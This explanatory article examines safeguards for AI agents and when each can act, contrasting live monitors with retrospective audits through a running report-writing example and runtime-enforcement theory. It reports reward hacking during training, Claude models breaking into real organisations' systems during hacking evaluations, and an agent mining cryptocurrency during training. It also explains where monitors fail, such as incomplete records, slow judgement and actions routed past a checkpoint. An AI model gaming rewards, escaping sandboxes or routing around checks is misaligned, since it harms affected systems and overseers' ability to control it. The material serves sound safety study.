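# Safeguards in training, evaluation and operation of AI systems: what each can change, and when

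## What are the three stages, and what is a run?

A safeguard for an AI system is a measure that makes harmful or unwanted behaviour less likely, or limits the damage when it happens. Developers can apply safeguards at three stages: training, when they build the model; evaluation, when they test it; and operation, when it does work for its users. In training, they can filter dangerous material out of the data. In evaluation, they can test whether the model will help someone attack a computer network. In operation, they can use a filter to block customers' requests for such help.

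Safeguards also differ in timing, and can act before, during or after a particular execution of the system. In practice, every stage has safeguards with each of these timings. Stage and timing are easy to confuse because "live" supervision sounds like something that happens to a finished product.

### Models, agents and trajectories

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights. The model first learns to predict text from the internet and other collections. Later phases shape it into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning. In this process, the model attempts tasks, a grading program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed and every copy of the model uses the same ones, though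 this would not hold for future systems that keep learning while in use.

By itself, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers surround it with software, known as a harness or scaffold, that gives it tools and lets it work in a loop. The model makes a tool call, which is a request in a set format, for instance for a database query. The harness carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before deciding what to do next. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) identifies an agent by whether the model decides, as it works, which actions to take, in what order and how many. The paper reports tasks that took a handful of steps and others that took thousands.

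In one of their scenarios, slightly expanded here, a company asks an agent to prepare a report. The agent reads customer records, opens financial data, writes the report and emails it to someone outside the company. Each step may be within the agent's permissions, but the email may still break company policy, only because of what the agent read earlier. Sending it is also irreversible, since the company cannot count on getting the report back once it has reached the recipient. If the company sets the same task again, the agent may take different steps, perhaps without ever opening the financial data.

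An agent's trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the ordered record of what it saw and did. Anthropic's guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses all three terms for the complete record of one attempt at a task, including tool calls, intermediate results and reasoning. The guide distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end of the attempt. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation. For the report-writing agent, the trajectory contains the queries, the draft and the command to send, and the outcome is a document in an outsider's inbox.

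A run is one execution with a start and an end. It can be a training run that lasts for weeks, a single test episode, or a session in which an agent works for a user.

### What an intervention changes

The simplest way to tell the stages apart is to ask what an intervention alters.

A safeguard applied in training changes the model's weights, so its effect persists wherever the model is used. In February 2026, while training a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model collects rewards without doing the task as intended. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the weights saved before the model had learned this behaviour, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

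An evaluation leaves the model's weights unchanged. It affects what the developer knows, and therefore whether the developer releases the model and with what restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the tests that preceded their release in September, mentions outside testers whose findings inform the launch decision. It also mentions "snapshots" of the model that staff take at various points in training, so a developer can evaluate a model before training ends. Testing a snapshot is still evaluation, because the test doesn't change the snapshot's weights. If a bad result leads the developer to train the model further, that further training is an intervention in the training stage.

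Test runs can also cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. An evaluation therefore needs its own safeguards, whatever it measures.

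An intervention during operation changes what the system does in use, and again leaves the weights unchanged. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted organisations. Operation can begin before public release, because developers use their new models internally.

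### Stage and timing

The timing of a safeguard depends on when a person or a program makes the key decision. A rule that engineers set before a run takes effect during the run, but it usually doesn't respond to what happens there. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes such rules in training. Agents practise in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and each sandbox has its own list of permitted network connections. One list allows access to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, but denies access to NPM, its JavaScript counterpart. The lists are meant to keep agents from getting answers through channels the designers did not intend.

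Permissions work similarly in operation. If the company denies the report-writing agent the use of email, the agent cannot email a report, whatever it has read. But Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent permitted both to query a database and to send email can leak the data, and that ordinary access control cannot distinguish harmless uses of the two permissions from harmful ones. The company has to grant or withhold email before it knows whether the agent will open the financial data.

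A decision during a run can draw on what has happened so far. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an early case from training. The model in training received partly written programs and had to make all their tests pass. A second model, GPT-4o, read its actions, final outputs and chain-of-thought (the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem) and flagged attempts to cheat. The model in training twice found a trick that worked in nearly all the training environments (the practice tasks with their tools and scoring). Each time, OpenAI's staff noticed the trick and patched the bugs that made it possible, and the rate of cheating fell steeply.

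The OpenAI case also shows that a run can contain other runs. A training run of this kind consists of many attempts at tasks, and each attempt is a short run with its own trajectory. The patches came too late to change the attempts in which the model had already cheated, but they could still affect the training run, which was ongoing. The terms "during" and "after" are therefore ambiguous unless the run is specified.

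The table below gives one real practice for each combination of stage and timing. In the top row, "run" means the whole training run.

| Stage | Before the run | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic re-certifies each repaired environment before it enters another training run | OpenAI staff patch bugs that the model has learned to exploit | Anthropic finds that some runs trained on chain-of-thought by accident, and traces the cause to misconfigurations |
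| Evaluation | Under Anthropic's rules, testers verify the sandbox and its network settings | A classifier blocks an attempt to escape the sandbox, ends the task and alerts a human (Anthropic) | Anthropic searches 141,006 test runs for unauthorised internet access |
| Operation | A company withholds email permission from an agent (Kaptein and colleagues) | Classifiers read inputs and outputs and block prohibited cyber activity (Anthropic) | Anthropic monitors its internal coding agents offline, from their records |

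General security equipment can be used to supervise training live. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on the training of an agent model named ROME, reports that the first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which flagged a burst of policy violations early one morning. The traffic was coming from the team's training servers. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. It also observed that processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency. The training curves had shown no earlier sign of trouble.

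Test runs can be interrupted too. After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic built a classifier, a small program that sorts behaviour into categories, to recognise when a model is aggressively probing its test environment or has unexpectedly obtained internet access. The classifier stops the action before the tool call goes through. Anthropic then made a similar one for training, but had to modify it so that the model would have no incentive to learn to evade it. An interruption in training may teach the model something as well as end the episode, so it is useful to distinguish training from testing even when a safeguard acts at the same point in both.

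Before that summer, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. This allowed incidents from as far back as April to go unnoticed until a review that began on 23 July. That review missed some transcripts, and when staff came across them in August, they found a fourth incident, which Anthropic dates to January. Anthropic believes real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

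### Words that hide the timing

Much of the standard vocabulary blurs these distinctions. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a security guide from the American research organisation RAND, divides a system's life into four phases: design, develop, deploy and operate. It places both training and evaluation under "develop". This suits the guide's purpose, which is to protect data, computers and model weights from attackers in each phase. But its overview of controls marks "runtime monitoring and anomaly detection" only in the deploy and operate phases. The guide does list logging and output checks under "develop", so it allows for some monitoring there. Taken literally, though, its placement of runtime monitoring excludes OpenAI's monitor and the alarm at Alibaba, both of which concerned training runs in progress.

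The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, distinguishes between auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during operation and investigating incidents after they occur. This division appears in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report that draws on 25 expert interviews, and in the accompanying UK AISI post, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* The names are sensible, but they have two weaknesses as a guide to timing.

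First, the three jobs are timed relative to deployment or an incident, not to a run. An audit before deployment may involve thousands of test episodes, and the word "audit" doesn't specify whether anyone could have stopped one of them. Anthropic's search in July doesn't fit any of the three jobs well. After another company's disclosure, staff were reviewing finished test runs to find out whether they had an incident to investigate.

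The other weakness is that the middle term, monitoring, doesn't always refer to the same stage. In a summary for the web forum LessWrong, lead author Jordan Taylor places monitoring "during training or deployment", which covers two stages. This version seems better, given how much live supervision of training already exists. Taylor also counts monitoring the training process for bad incentives as a neglected area of oversight, along with logging and incident response.

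The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "monitoring" most broadly. In March 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It defines monitoring as "any type of measurement, potentially 'continuous'", and gives tracking, evaluation and data collection as examples. The survey covers only systems already in at least partial working use, which excludes training and most testing. For those systems, the definition includes instruments whether or not they can intervene.

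Rao and colleagues set out to collect unsettled questions in their survey, and one of these is when to monitor. Workshop participants asked how often monitoring should happen, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others wanted to know how monitoring differs from an audit, and who can act if monitoring reveals something. These questions are hard to answer while the word "monitoring" covers every kind of measurement.

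Suppose that the company with the report-writing agent installs a dashboard that counts outgoing emails, a monthly review of trajectories, and a check that reads the trajectory so far whenever the agent tries to send something and can hold the message. All three are monitoring under the NIST definition, but only the check can stop the agent from sending the financial data outside the company. The check is a live monitor because it reads a run in progress and is connected to something that can change the run. It can therefore steer the run, which means changing its later course. The monthly review is a retrospective audit, which examines runs that have already ended. The dashboard, even if it updates every second, is not a live monitor until someone connects it to something that can stop the agent.

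## What does instrumentation need in order to act during a run?

Instrumentation is the equipment that records a run and, in some designs, can also act on it. Engineers used it on conventional software long before AI agents existed. In *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report on checking programs as they run, Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues point out that instrumentation also determines whether a monitor runs alongside the program or only after it has finished. They call a monitor's reaction active if it changes the program's execution and passive if it leaves the execution more or less unchanged.

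To steer a run, instrumentation needs a signal from the run, a way to judge that signal, a way to act on the judgement, and enough time to act before harm occurs.

Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, contains a small example with all four. A hook is a program that users attach to a particular point in the agent's work. In the example, the agent tries to run the command "rm -rf /tmp/build", which deletes a folder and its contents. Claude Code first sends the hook the text of the command, which is the signal. The hook searches the text for "rm -rf" and returns "deny", which is the judgement. Claude Code then cancels the command and shows the model the reason. There is enough time because Claude Code waits for the hook's result before running the command. The judgement is crude, because the script would miss "rm -fr", which does the same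 thing.

### The signal and the judgement

A monitor can only check the data it receives. If the company with the report-writing agent installs a monitor that reads only outgoing emails, the monitor has no record of whether the agent opened the financial data.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, tested what happens when monitors receive incomplete records. The paper describes AgenticRV, a framework for connecting different monitors to the same agent. In one test, the rules allowed an agent to send a report about an incident only if that incident had been approved, and also restricted the report's destination and content. Of eight attempts to send a report, six broke a rule. With complete records, the monitors blocked those six and allowed the other two. Ferrando then kept the monitoring rule the same but removed information from the records. Without the labels that tied each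 record to its incident, approval for one incident let through a report about another. When the approval monitor received the sending requests but not the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports.

Ordinary code can check whether a recipient is outside the company or whether the agent has opened a certain database, but it is much less clear when to interrupt an agent that merely seems to be doing badly. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained annotators used the same guidelines to mark where they would interrupt a software-debugging agent in a single trajectory of 56 actions. Their agreement on the location was 0.047, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People would probably agree more readily about a leak of financial data. But if a monitor's task is roughly "step in when the agent is in trouble", there may be no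 agreed right answer to train or test it on.

One response is to require specific evidence before intervening. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a monitor that intervenes only when an explicit sign supports it, such as repeated identical tool calls or actions that have drifted from the current goal. The monitor treats destructive actions more strictly than information-gathering.

### The means of acting

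Ferrando distinguishes two kinds of event that a monitor can receive. An observation event reports an action without delaying it. A decision event comes before an action, and the software holds the action until the monitors have responded. A notice sent just before a tool call is still an observation event if nothing holds the call.

Claude Code has hooks that run before and after a tool call. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, an objection from the hook before the call "blocks the tool call", but the hook after the call cannot block it because the "tool already ran".

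A setting can also determine whether a check finishes in time to prevent an action. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a check on the user's input runs in parallel with the model by default. This saves time, but according to the documentation, the model may already have run tools when the check triggers. With the other setting, the check finishes before the model starts. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) describes the same trade-off in conventional software. Monitors that run in step with a program have the most control but can slow it down, while fully independent ones interfere very little but may detect problems late.

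The company's live dashboard lacks a means of acting. A light that turned red above a certain number of emails would give it a simple judgement, but the agent would carry on regardless. A person watching the screen could press a stop button. The person and the button would then be the means of acting, but they would work only while somebody was watching.

Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, makes control part of the definition of the whole category. To belong to it, a system must meet three conditions:

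- It operates while the agent is running, with a continuous view of its state.
- It actively intervenes and changes how the run proceeds.
- It takes account of the run's history, and not only the latest prompt.

A system that observes failures but cannot alter the run does not count as acting during it. Cruz classes his own earlier system, VIGIL, as a precursor because it analyses logs and triggers repairs from outside the agent's working loop.

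The paper is a conceptual proposal with no experiments, so it offers no evidence on how well such systems work. The condition about history seems too strict for live monitors in general, since the hook that blocks "rm -rf" needs no history. It does suit the report-writing agent, whose email is a problem only because of what the agent read earlier. Cruz wants systems to respond before failures become irreversible, but none of the three conditions includes a deadline.

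Holding an action doesn't by itself guarantee prevention either. Ferrando proves that it does under four assumptions: every harmful effect passes through a checkpoint; checks and actions take place one at a time, so that the monitor judges the actual situation; the monitor rejects every forbidden action; and a rejection or a breakdown of the monitor stops the action. The first assumption is easy to violate in practice. For example, a checkpoint on email won't stop an agent from uploading the report to a public folder.

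### Four places to put a check

*SARC* (state, action space, reward and constraints; Besanson, 2026) sets out where in an agent's work each kind of check belongs. Its design has four points of control.

The Pre-Action Gate examines an action before the software carries it out and can block it. For the report-writing agent, it is the only one of the three automatic checks that can reliably stop a single email from being sent.

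The Action-Time Monitor works while a tool is running and can interrupt it. It suits actions that take a while or build up gradually, such as a process that is running up costs. If the agent were emailing the report to 500 people one after another, this monitor could stop it before most of the emails went out, but a single email is sent too quickly to interrupt.

Before the agent takes its next step, the Post-Action Auditor compares the situation before and after the previous action. It can prevent the next action but not the one it examines, so its value depends on which action it follows. It can stop the email if it runs just after the agent opens the financial data, but not once the email has been sent.

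The Escalation Router passes a flagged action to a person and returns the person's decision to the agent. How much the person can prevent depends on what raised the flag. If it was the Pre-Action Gate, the action hasn't happened yet and the person can still stop it.

Besanson's principle is to enforce each rule at the strongest point available, so if software can check a strict rule before an action, that check should never be left until afterwards. In a simulated purchasing task, repeated with 50 random seeds, an agent under SARC made no forbidden purchases. This is limited evidence, because the checks in the simulation had exact rules and made no errors of judgement. When Besanson introduced errors into the rules and their enforcement, violations returned. The simulation supports the placement of the checks, but it doesn't show how often a company's own checks would be right.

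### What each reaction requires

Once a monitor has reached a judgement, several reactions are possible. Each requires something different from the software around the agent.

| Reaction | Effect on the report-writing run | What the surrounding system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The email is not sent, and the agent can try something else | A checkpoint that holds the tool call |
| Replace | The agent sends a version without the financial data | A held call, a suitable substitute and a new check on that substitute |
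| Pause | The run stops where it is and can continue later | A saved state and a way to resume from it |
| Roll back | The run returns to an earlier point | Records of the earlier state and the power to restore it |
| Escalate | A manager decides about the email | An available person, enough context and a default if nobody answers |
| Terminate | The run ends | Control over the agent and over any work it has passed to other systems |

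A given system may support only some of these. Ferrando's framework provides for all of them except full rollback. Instead, it offers compensation, a later action that makes up for an earlier one. At the checkpoints implemented so far, it can allow, log, block or replace an action. Termination can also be more limited than it seems, because the company can receive progress updates from another organisation's agent without having any power to stop it.

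In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a run pauses when a tool call needs approval. The software records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns the pending request with a state from which the run can resume. The developer's application approves or rejects the request, and the run continues from the saved state. OpenAI stresses that this is still the same run, even if the application has stored the state and the decision arrives much later, so the decision can still change what the run does.

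Instrumentation can replace what an agent reads as well as what it does. *AgentTether* adds its corrections to the result of a tool call before the agent receives it. The tool has already run by then, but the correction arrives in time for the agent's next decision.

Rolling back is the most demanding reaction. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) observe in *Revisable by Design* that software can always return the agent's own state to an earlier point, because that state is data. Restoring the outside world exactly is harder. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three requirements: there must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever is acting must already be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

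If the agent overwrites a private draft, a saved copy may satisfy all three conditions. The email to an outsider doesn't meet the last condition, even if the company keeps backups. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as "compensable" because the sender can follow it with a correction, and reserve "irreversible" for actions with no acceptable remedy. But the correction doesn't remove the financial data from the recipient's inbox, so the email is irreversible in the sense that its effects can't be fully undone.

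Rollback can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy erased legitimate changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit. A more careful method merged the two sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that a system can't undo an action later unless it records how to undo it at the time. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) keeps a log of the agent's actions and, if the task fails beyond repair, compensates for them in reverse order. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the next one. The survey calls rollback the rarest capability it examined.

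### Enough time

A monitor can have a good signal, sound judgement and a working stop button, and still be too slow. If nothing holds the action, the timing condition is:

**time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time from the first signal to the irreversible action**

Suppose the report-writing agent opens the financial data, the first signal, at minute 3 and sends the email at minute 4. That gives the monitor 60 seconds to act. These figures, and the later ones for this agent, are illustrative.

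One monitor takes 3 seconds: 1 second to receive the record, 1.5 seconds to judge it and half a second to stop the agent. It stops the run 57 seconds before the email would have gone out. Another monitor takes 30 minutes, perhaps because a person reviews the records in batches. Its verdict arrives at minute 33, when the email has been in the recipient's inbox for 29 minutes. The reviewer may well have better judgement, but by then the company can't prevent the disclosure, though it can still ask the recipient to delete the report. Even the faster monitor would be too late if the agent wrote and sent the report within 2 seconds of opening the data.

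Most of the delay is likely to come from the judgement. Ferrando measured the time that AgenticRV itself adds at a checkpoint, using monitors that answered immediately. A guarded tool call took about 0.3 milliseconds without monitors and 1.2 milliseconds with eight. Besanson estimates that a call to a strong language model takes tens of seconds, and advises against using one as a check during a run because of this delay and because such models are unpredictable. That advice is sensible for a rule about recipients and databases, but it is harder to follow when somebody has to read the report to know whether it contains anything confidential.

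Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, use a fairly small language model as the monitor and measure its timing in steps. For each unsafe trajectory, they mark the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which an intervention would still prevent the harm. During training, the monitor earns the most credit for letting the agent continue before the risk is visible, and for asking for clarification between that point and the policy violation. At the last step where the harm can still be prevented, only stopping the agent earns credit.

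The monitor was tested on recorded trajectories, so it had no live agent to stop. For the smaller of the two models, the first intervention came at the last preventable step or one step before it in 59% of unsafe trajectories. In about 20% it came earlier, which would have cut off more of the agent's harmless work. In the remaining 21% it came too late or not at all.

### Moving the deadline, and paying for it

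The company can hold every message to an outsider until its review is finished. The email then doesn't leave at minute 4, so the 30-minute review can prevent the disclosure too.

Holding emails for review also delays the harmless ones. If the slow review begins at minute 3, a harmless report leaves at minute 33, which is 29 minutes late. If the review requires the finished report, it cannot begin until minute 4, and the email leaves at minute 34. The 3-second monitor delays the email by at most 3 seconds.

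Much of a half-hour delay may be spent in a queue. Besanson uses a standard queueing model to estimate how long escalated actions wait for a person. In the simplest version, one reviewer handles requests that arrive at random, and the average time from request to answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive. A reviewer who needs 5 minutes per email on average can handle 12 an hour. If 6 arrive per hour, the average wait for an answer is 10 minutes. It rises to 30 minutes with 10 per hour and to an hour with 11. At 12 or more, the model has no stable average and the backlog keeps growing. When the reviewer is near capacity, setting the monitor to hold slightly more emails can therefore make the average wait much longer.

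Someone also has to decide what happens when no answer comes. In Besanson's example, purchase orders of €50,000 or more wait up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system refuses them if nobody responds. Besanson calls this limit the "reversibility window", defined elsewhere in the paper as the time in which an action can still be undone. The name is confusing because a held order has not been placed, so there is nothing to undo. The limit is how long the business is prepared to wait. Refusing by default blocks some legitimate orders when managers are busy, but approving by default would let orders through without review whenever the queue is long.

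Holding fewer actions reduces the burden. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings of 536 agent tools put 333 in the lowest class, for actions such as reading that leave nothing to undo, and 115 in the highest. These ratings are uncertain because a reviewer working with AI assistance agreed with only 75 of 148 and thought most of the others should be higher. Waghmare and Sufi also built a rule that closely fits the report-writing agent. Once an agent has read data, any action that could send data out requires approval, unless the destination is on an approved list.

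In the records of 1,209 harmless test runs, this rule and the ordinary approval requirements would together have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. Waiting for answers would add about 5 seconds to the average run if each answer took 3 seconds, and about 47 minutes if each took 30 minutes.

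## Why can a retrospective audit not steer the run it examines?

The company with the report-writing agent could avoid these delays by letting every email go and having someone review the trajectories at the end of the month. The reviewer would have plenty of time and a complete record of each run, but no way to change any of the runs. The argument for this is short:

1. To steer a run is to change its later course.
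2. The course of a run can change only while at least one of its actions is open, meaning that the agent has not yet taken it or that some software is still holding it.
3. A judgement can therefore steer a run only if it arrives while an action is open.
4. The judgement of a retrospective audit arrives after the run has ended, when none of its actions is open.
5. A retrospective audit therefore cannot steer the run it examines.

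Two of these claims need testing, and the rest are definitions or inferences. The first to test is that a run can change only while an action is open. The second is that no action is open by the time an audit produces its judgement.

### When is an action still open?

A company decides on a rule such as withholding email permission before the run, when it can still allow or block any action, so such a rule is not an example of a retrospective audit steering the run it examines.

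Whether an audit comes too late depends on when we consider the run over. Suppose the agent schedules its email for nine in the morning and finishes its session the evening before. A reviewer who reads the trajectory at eight can still cancel the email. It seems best to say that the run lasts until its last pending action has taken effect or become impossible, which makes this reviewer part of a slow live monitor. The same applies to the paused runs in OpenAI's toolkit. This definition makes the claim that a retrospective audit cannot steer its own run partly true by definition. The claim is still useful in practice because the company has to ask what was pending when the reviewer reached a verdict, whatever it calls the review.

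*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting agent failures, uses "auditing" for judgements made before, during and after a run. Some audits in this sense can steer the run, so the argument here applies only to those that begin after the run has ended.

A judgement must arrive in time to steer a run, but it can arrive in time and still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested how well detectors could tell failed runs from successful ones after reading 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the record. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 376 runs of software tasks, one detector scored 0.74 after the first quarter, though this point cannot be identified while a run is still going. On 660 runs in which agents used tools to handle users' requests, no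 detector reached the benchmark's threshold of 0.70, even with the full record. Waiting for those runs to finish would have given up the chance to intervene without producing a reliable verdict.

A timely check can still miss an action if it is in the wrong place. *guardscope* (2026) lists 15 routes from a model's decision to its effect, and a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where engineers placed it.

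### The same score before and after the email

Kaptein and colleagues express the difference between early and late judgement formally. They treat each company policy as a function:

**π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1**

Here A is the agent, including registered details such as its purpose and risk class. P is its path, meaning the steps it has completed, and s\* is the proposed next action. Σ is the shared state, which holds facts about all of the company's agents. A bank might need Σ if one of its agents has seen data about a pending deal and then delegates work to an agent on the trading side, because neither agent's path necessarily contains a violation by itself. The output is the probability that s\* would violate the policy.

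Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

To combine n policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate a violation score:

**v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ... (1 − pₙ)**

Each bracket is the chance that the action complies with one policy. If the policies are independent, the product is the chance that it complies with all of them, and v is the chance that it violates at least one.

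Three of the paper's policies apply to the email. The approval policy returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and its path contains no human approval, and 0 otherwise. The data-export policy takes the sensitivity rating of the most sensitive data the agent has touched and divides it by the maximum rating, so if the financial data rate 3 out of 5, the score is 0.6. The length policy's score rises with the number of steps, so an agent that has used 10 of its 100 permitted steps scores 0.1. These numbers are illustrative.

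Without approval, v = 1 − (1 − 1)(1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.1) = 1, because one certain violation makes v equal 1 whatever the other scores are. With a manager's approval in the path, v = 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.1) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64.

| Moment of the calculation | Violation score | What the company can still do about the email |
|---|---|---|
| Before sending, approval missing | 1 | Block it or ask for approval |
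| Before sending, approval recorded | 0.64 | Allow it, pause it or block it |
| After sending, approval recorded | 0.64 | Record the violation and alert someone |

The company chooses the thresholds. If it blocks everything above 0.5, the email stays inside the company even though a manager has approved it. A company that wants the manager's decision to be final would need a different data-export policy.

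In the implementation that Kaptein and colleagues describe, scores indicate severity, and nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations, so a score of 0.64 doesn't mean that 64 out of 100 such emails would break the rules. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 also produce a combined score of 0.64, although none of those scores alone would justify blocking the email. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, so it is useful here because it makes the timing explicit.

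Kaptein and colleagues require policies to be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same score. A reviewer who has the agent's details, the path, the proposed action and the shared state from that moment can therefore reproduce the 0.64 exactly a month later. By then, though, the proposed action, s\*, is a completed step in the path. The company can learn about its controls from the reviewer's conclusion that the software should have blocked the email, but the email has already been sent.

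The paper calls evaluation before an action "prospective" and evaluation from logs afterwards "retrospective". It treats retrospective evaluation as a fallback for companies that don't control the agent's environment, for example because they use an outside service that supplies logs but no way to intercept actions. However, these terms refer to individual steps. Like Besanson's Post-Action Auditor, retrospective evaluation in this sense comes too late to change the step it examines, but it can still affect the run if there are steps left.

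A company can check actions beforehand and also audit them afterwards, since each check leaves a record that the audit can use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a check that intercepts an email, compares the draft with the company's data policy, requests human approval if necessary, and produces a signed and timestamped record whether or not the email goes out.

### What can a monitor enforce?

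Computer scientists studied this question for conventional programs long before AI agents existed. They asked which rules a monitor can enforce. A monitor enforces a rule if it prevents every run that breaks the rule and leaves permitted runs unchanged. Without the second condition, a monitor could enforce almost any prohibition by blocking every action.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that observe a program step by step and can respond only by halting it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, a technical term for rules that some bad thing must never happen. Any violation of a safety property shows within a finite part of the run, and nothing the program does later can make that run acceptable.

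One of Schneider's examples, a rule against sending messages after reading a file, is close to the rule that the company needs. Its monitor starts in a state that allows any action and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. The second state allows everything except sending, so the monitor halts the program if it then tries to send a message. If the rule instead prohibited emailing an outsider after opening the financial data, the monitor would stop the report.

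By contrast, a monitor of this kind cannot guarantee that a customer who pays will eventually receive the service. The service could still come however long the customer has waited, so no finite part of the run proves a violation. Halting the program would prevent the service from ever coming. Schneider also excludes rules that depend on comparing different runs. A monitor that observes only one run cannot check them, though a review of many runs sometimes can.

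Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), showed that monitors with more powers can enforce more rules. The monitors they call edit automata can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold an action while signalling to the program that the action has succeeded, then release it if the whole sequence turns out to be valid. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

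Suppose the company requires an entry in a disclosure register for every report sent outside the company, and lets the agent write the entry either before or after sending. The monitor can hold the email and return a success message, then release both the email and the entry once the agent writes the entry. If the agent never writes it, the email is never sent. A monitor that could only halt the agent would have to decide at the moment of sending whether to let the email go without knowing if an entry would follow, or halt an agent that might be about to write one.

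A monitor can hold back an action and simulate it as long as nothing that follows depends on the action's effects in the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this limit with email. A monitor cannot simulate sending an email and then decide whether to send it based on what the program does with the reply, because the recipient can reply only to an email that has really been sent.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents that use tools. In Ray's model, a gate allows or blocks each action before it happens and cannot retract an action it has allowed. Such a gate cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it also obstructs an agent that would have confirmed. Suppression remains practical where software can delay an effect. *Withholding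 the Completing Chunk* (2026) applies suppression to text that a model produces piece by piece, with a check before each release.

The theories of halting monitors and edit automata generally assume that a monitor can stop whatever it observes, but Schneider noted an exception. A rule that sets a fixed limit, in seconds, on how long anyone may wait for a resource is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it because no monitor can stop time. If the rule counts the program's steps instead, halting the program prevents a violation.

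*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and those it can only observe. If an action that it can only observe breaks a rule, the monitor "detects the violation but cannot prevent it".

A monitor can prevent a violation only if it controls the action that would complete it. In one example, nobody may log in for three units of time after a failure. The monitor controls neither the failure nor the clock, but it can enforce the rule by blocking the login. In another example, the system must answer each request within three units of time. This rule is broken when time runs out before the system answers, which the monitor can detect but not prevent.

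In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé (2018) sort actions into four classes, according to whether a monitor can suppress them, insert them, do both or do neither. They count sending an email as an action that a monitor can suppress but not insert. They also prove that giving a monitor more control over an action never reduces the set of rules it can enforce. A monitor that can only observe actions can enforce only the rule that no run could break.

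A retrospective audit seems to be this extreme case. This is an inference from the two papers' definitions, since neither paper is about audits. The reviewer can observe every action in a finished trajectory but can control none of them. Basin and colleagues classify actions by kind, whereas for an audit the class depends on the time. In the earlier example, the company could control the email until minute 4 and could only observe it from then on.

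The company's unconnected dashboard belongs in the same class, so lateness is only one possible reason for a lack of control.

### Audits can change the next run

Companies audit their agents to change what the agents do, and a retrospective audit can change later runs. If a review in January finds that an agent has emailed financial data to outsiders, the company can withhold the agent's email permission in February. Kaptein and colleagues provide for this by allowing the findings of a retrospective review to feed into the checks that an agent must pass before it starts another task.

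This is a good reason to audit, but the audit doesn't change the January runs. The objection does show that the claim must be about a specific run, because a review of finished attempts can still steer the training run that contains them, as in OpenAI's case.

Records of finished runs also can't fully show what a proposed gate would do. When a gate blocks an action, the agent may do something else, and a record made without the gate doesn't contain that response. The report-writing agent, for example, might accept that it cannot send the email, or it might upload the report to a public folder. Ray proves this limit with two imaginary systems that produce identical records when nothing intervenes. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation, but no analysis of the original records can distinguish them.

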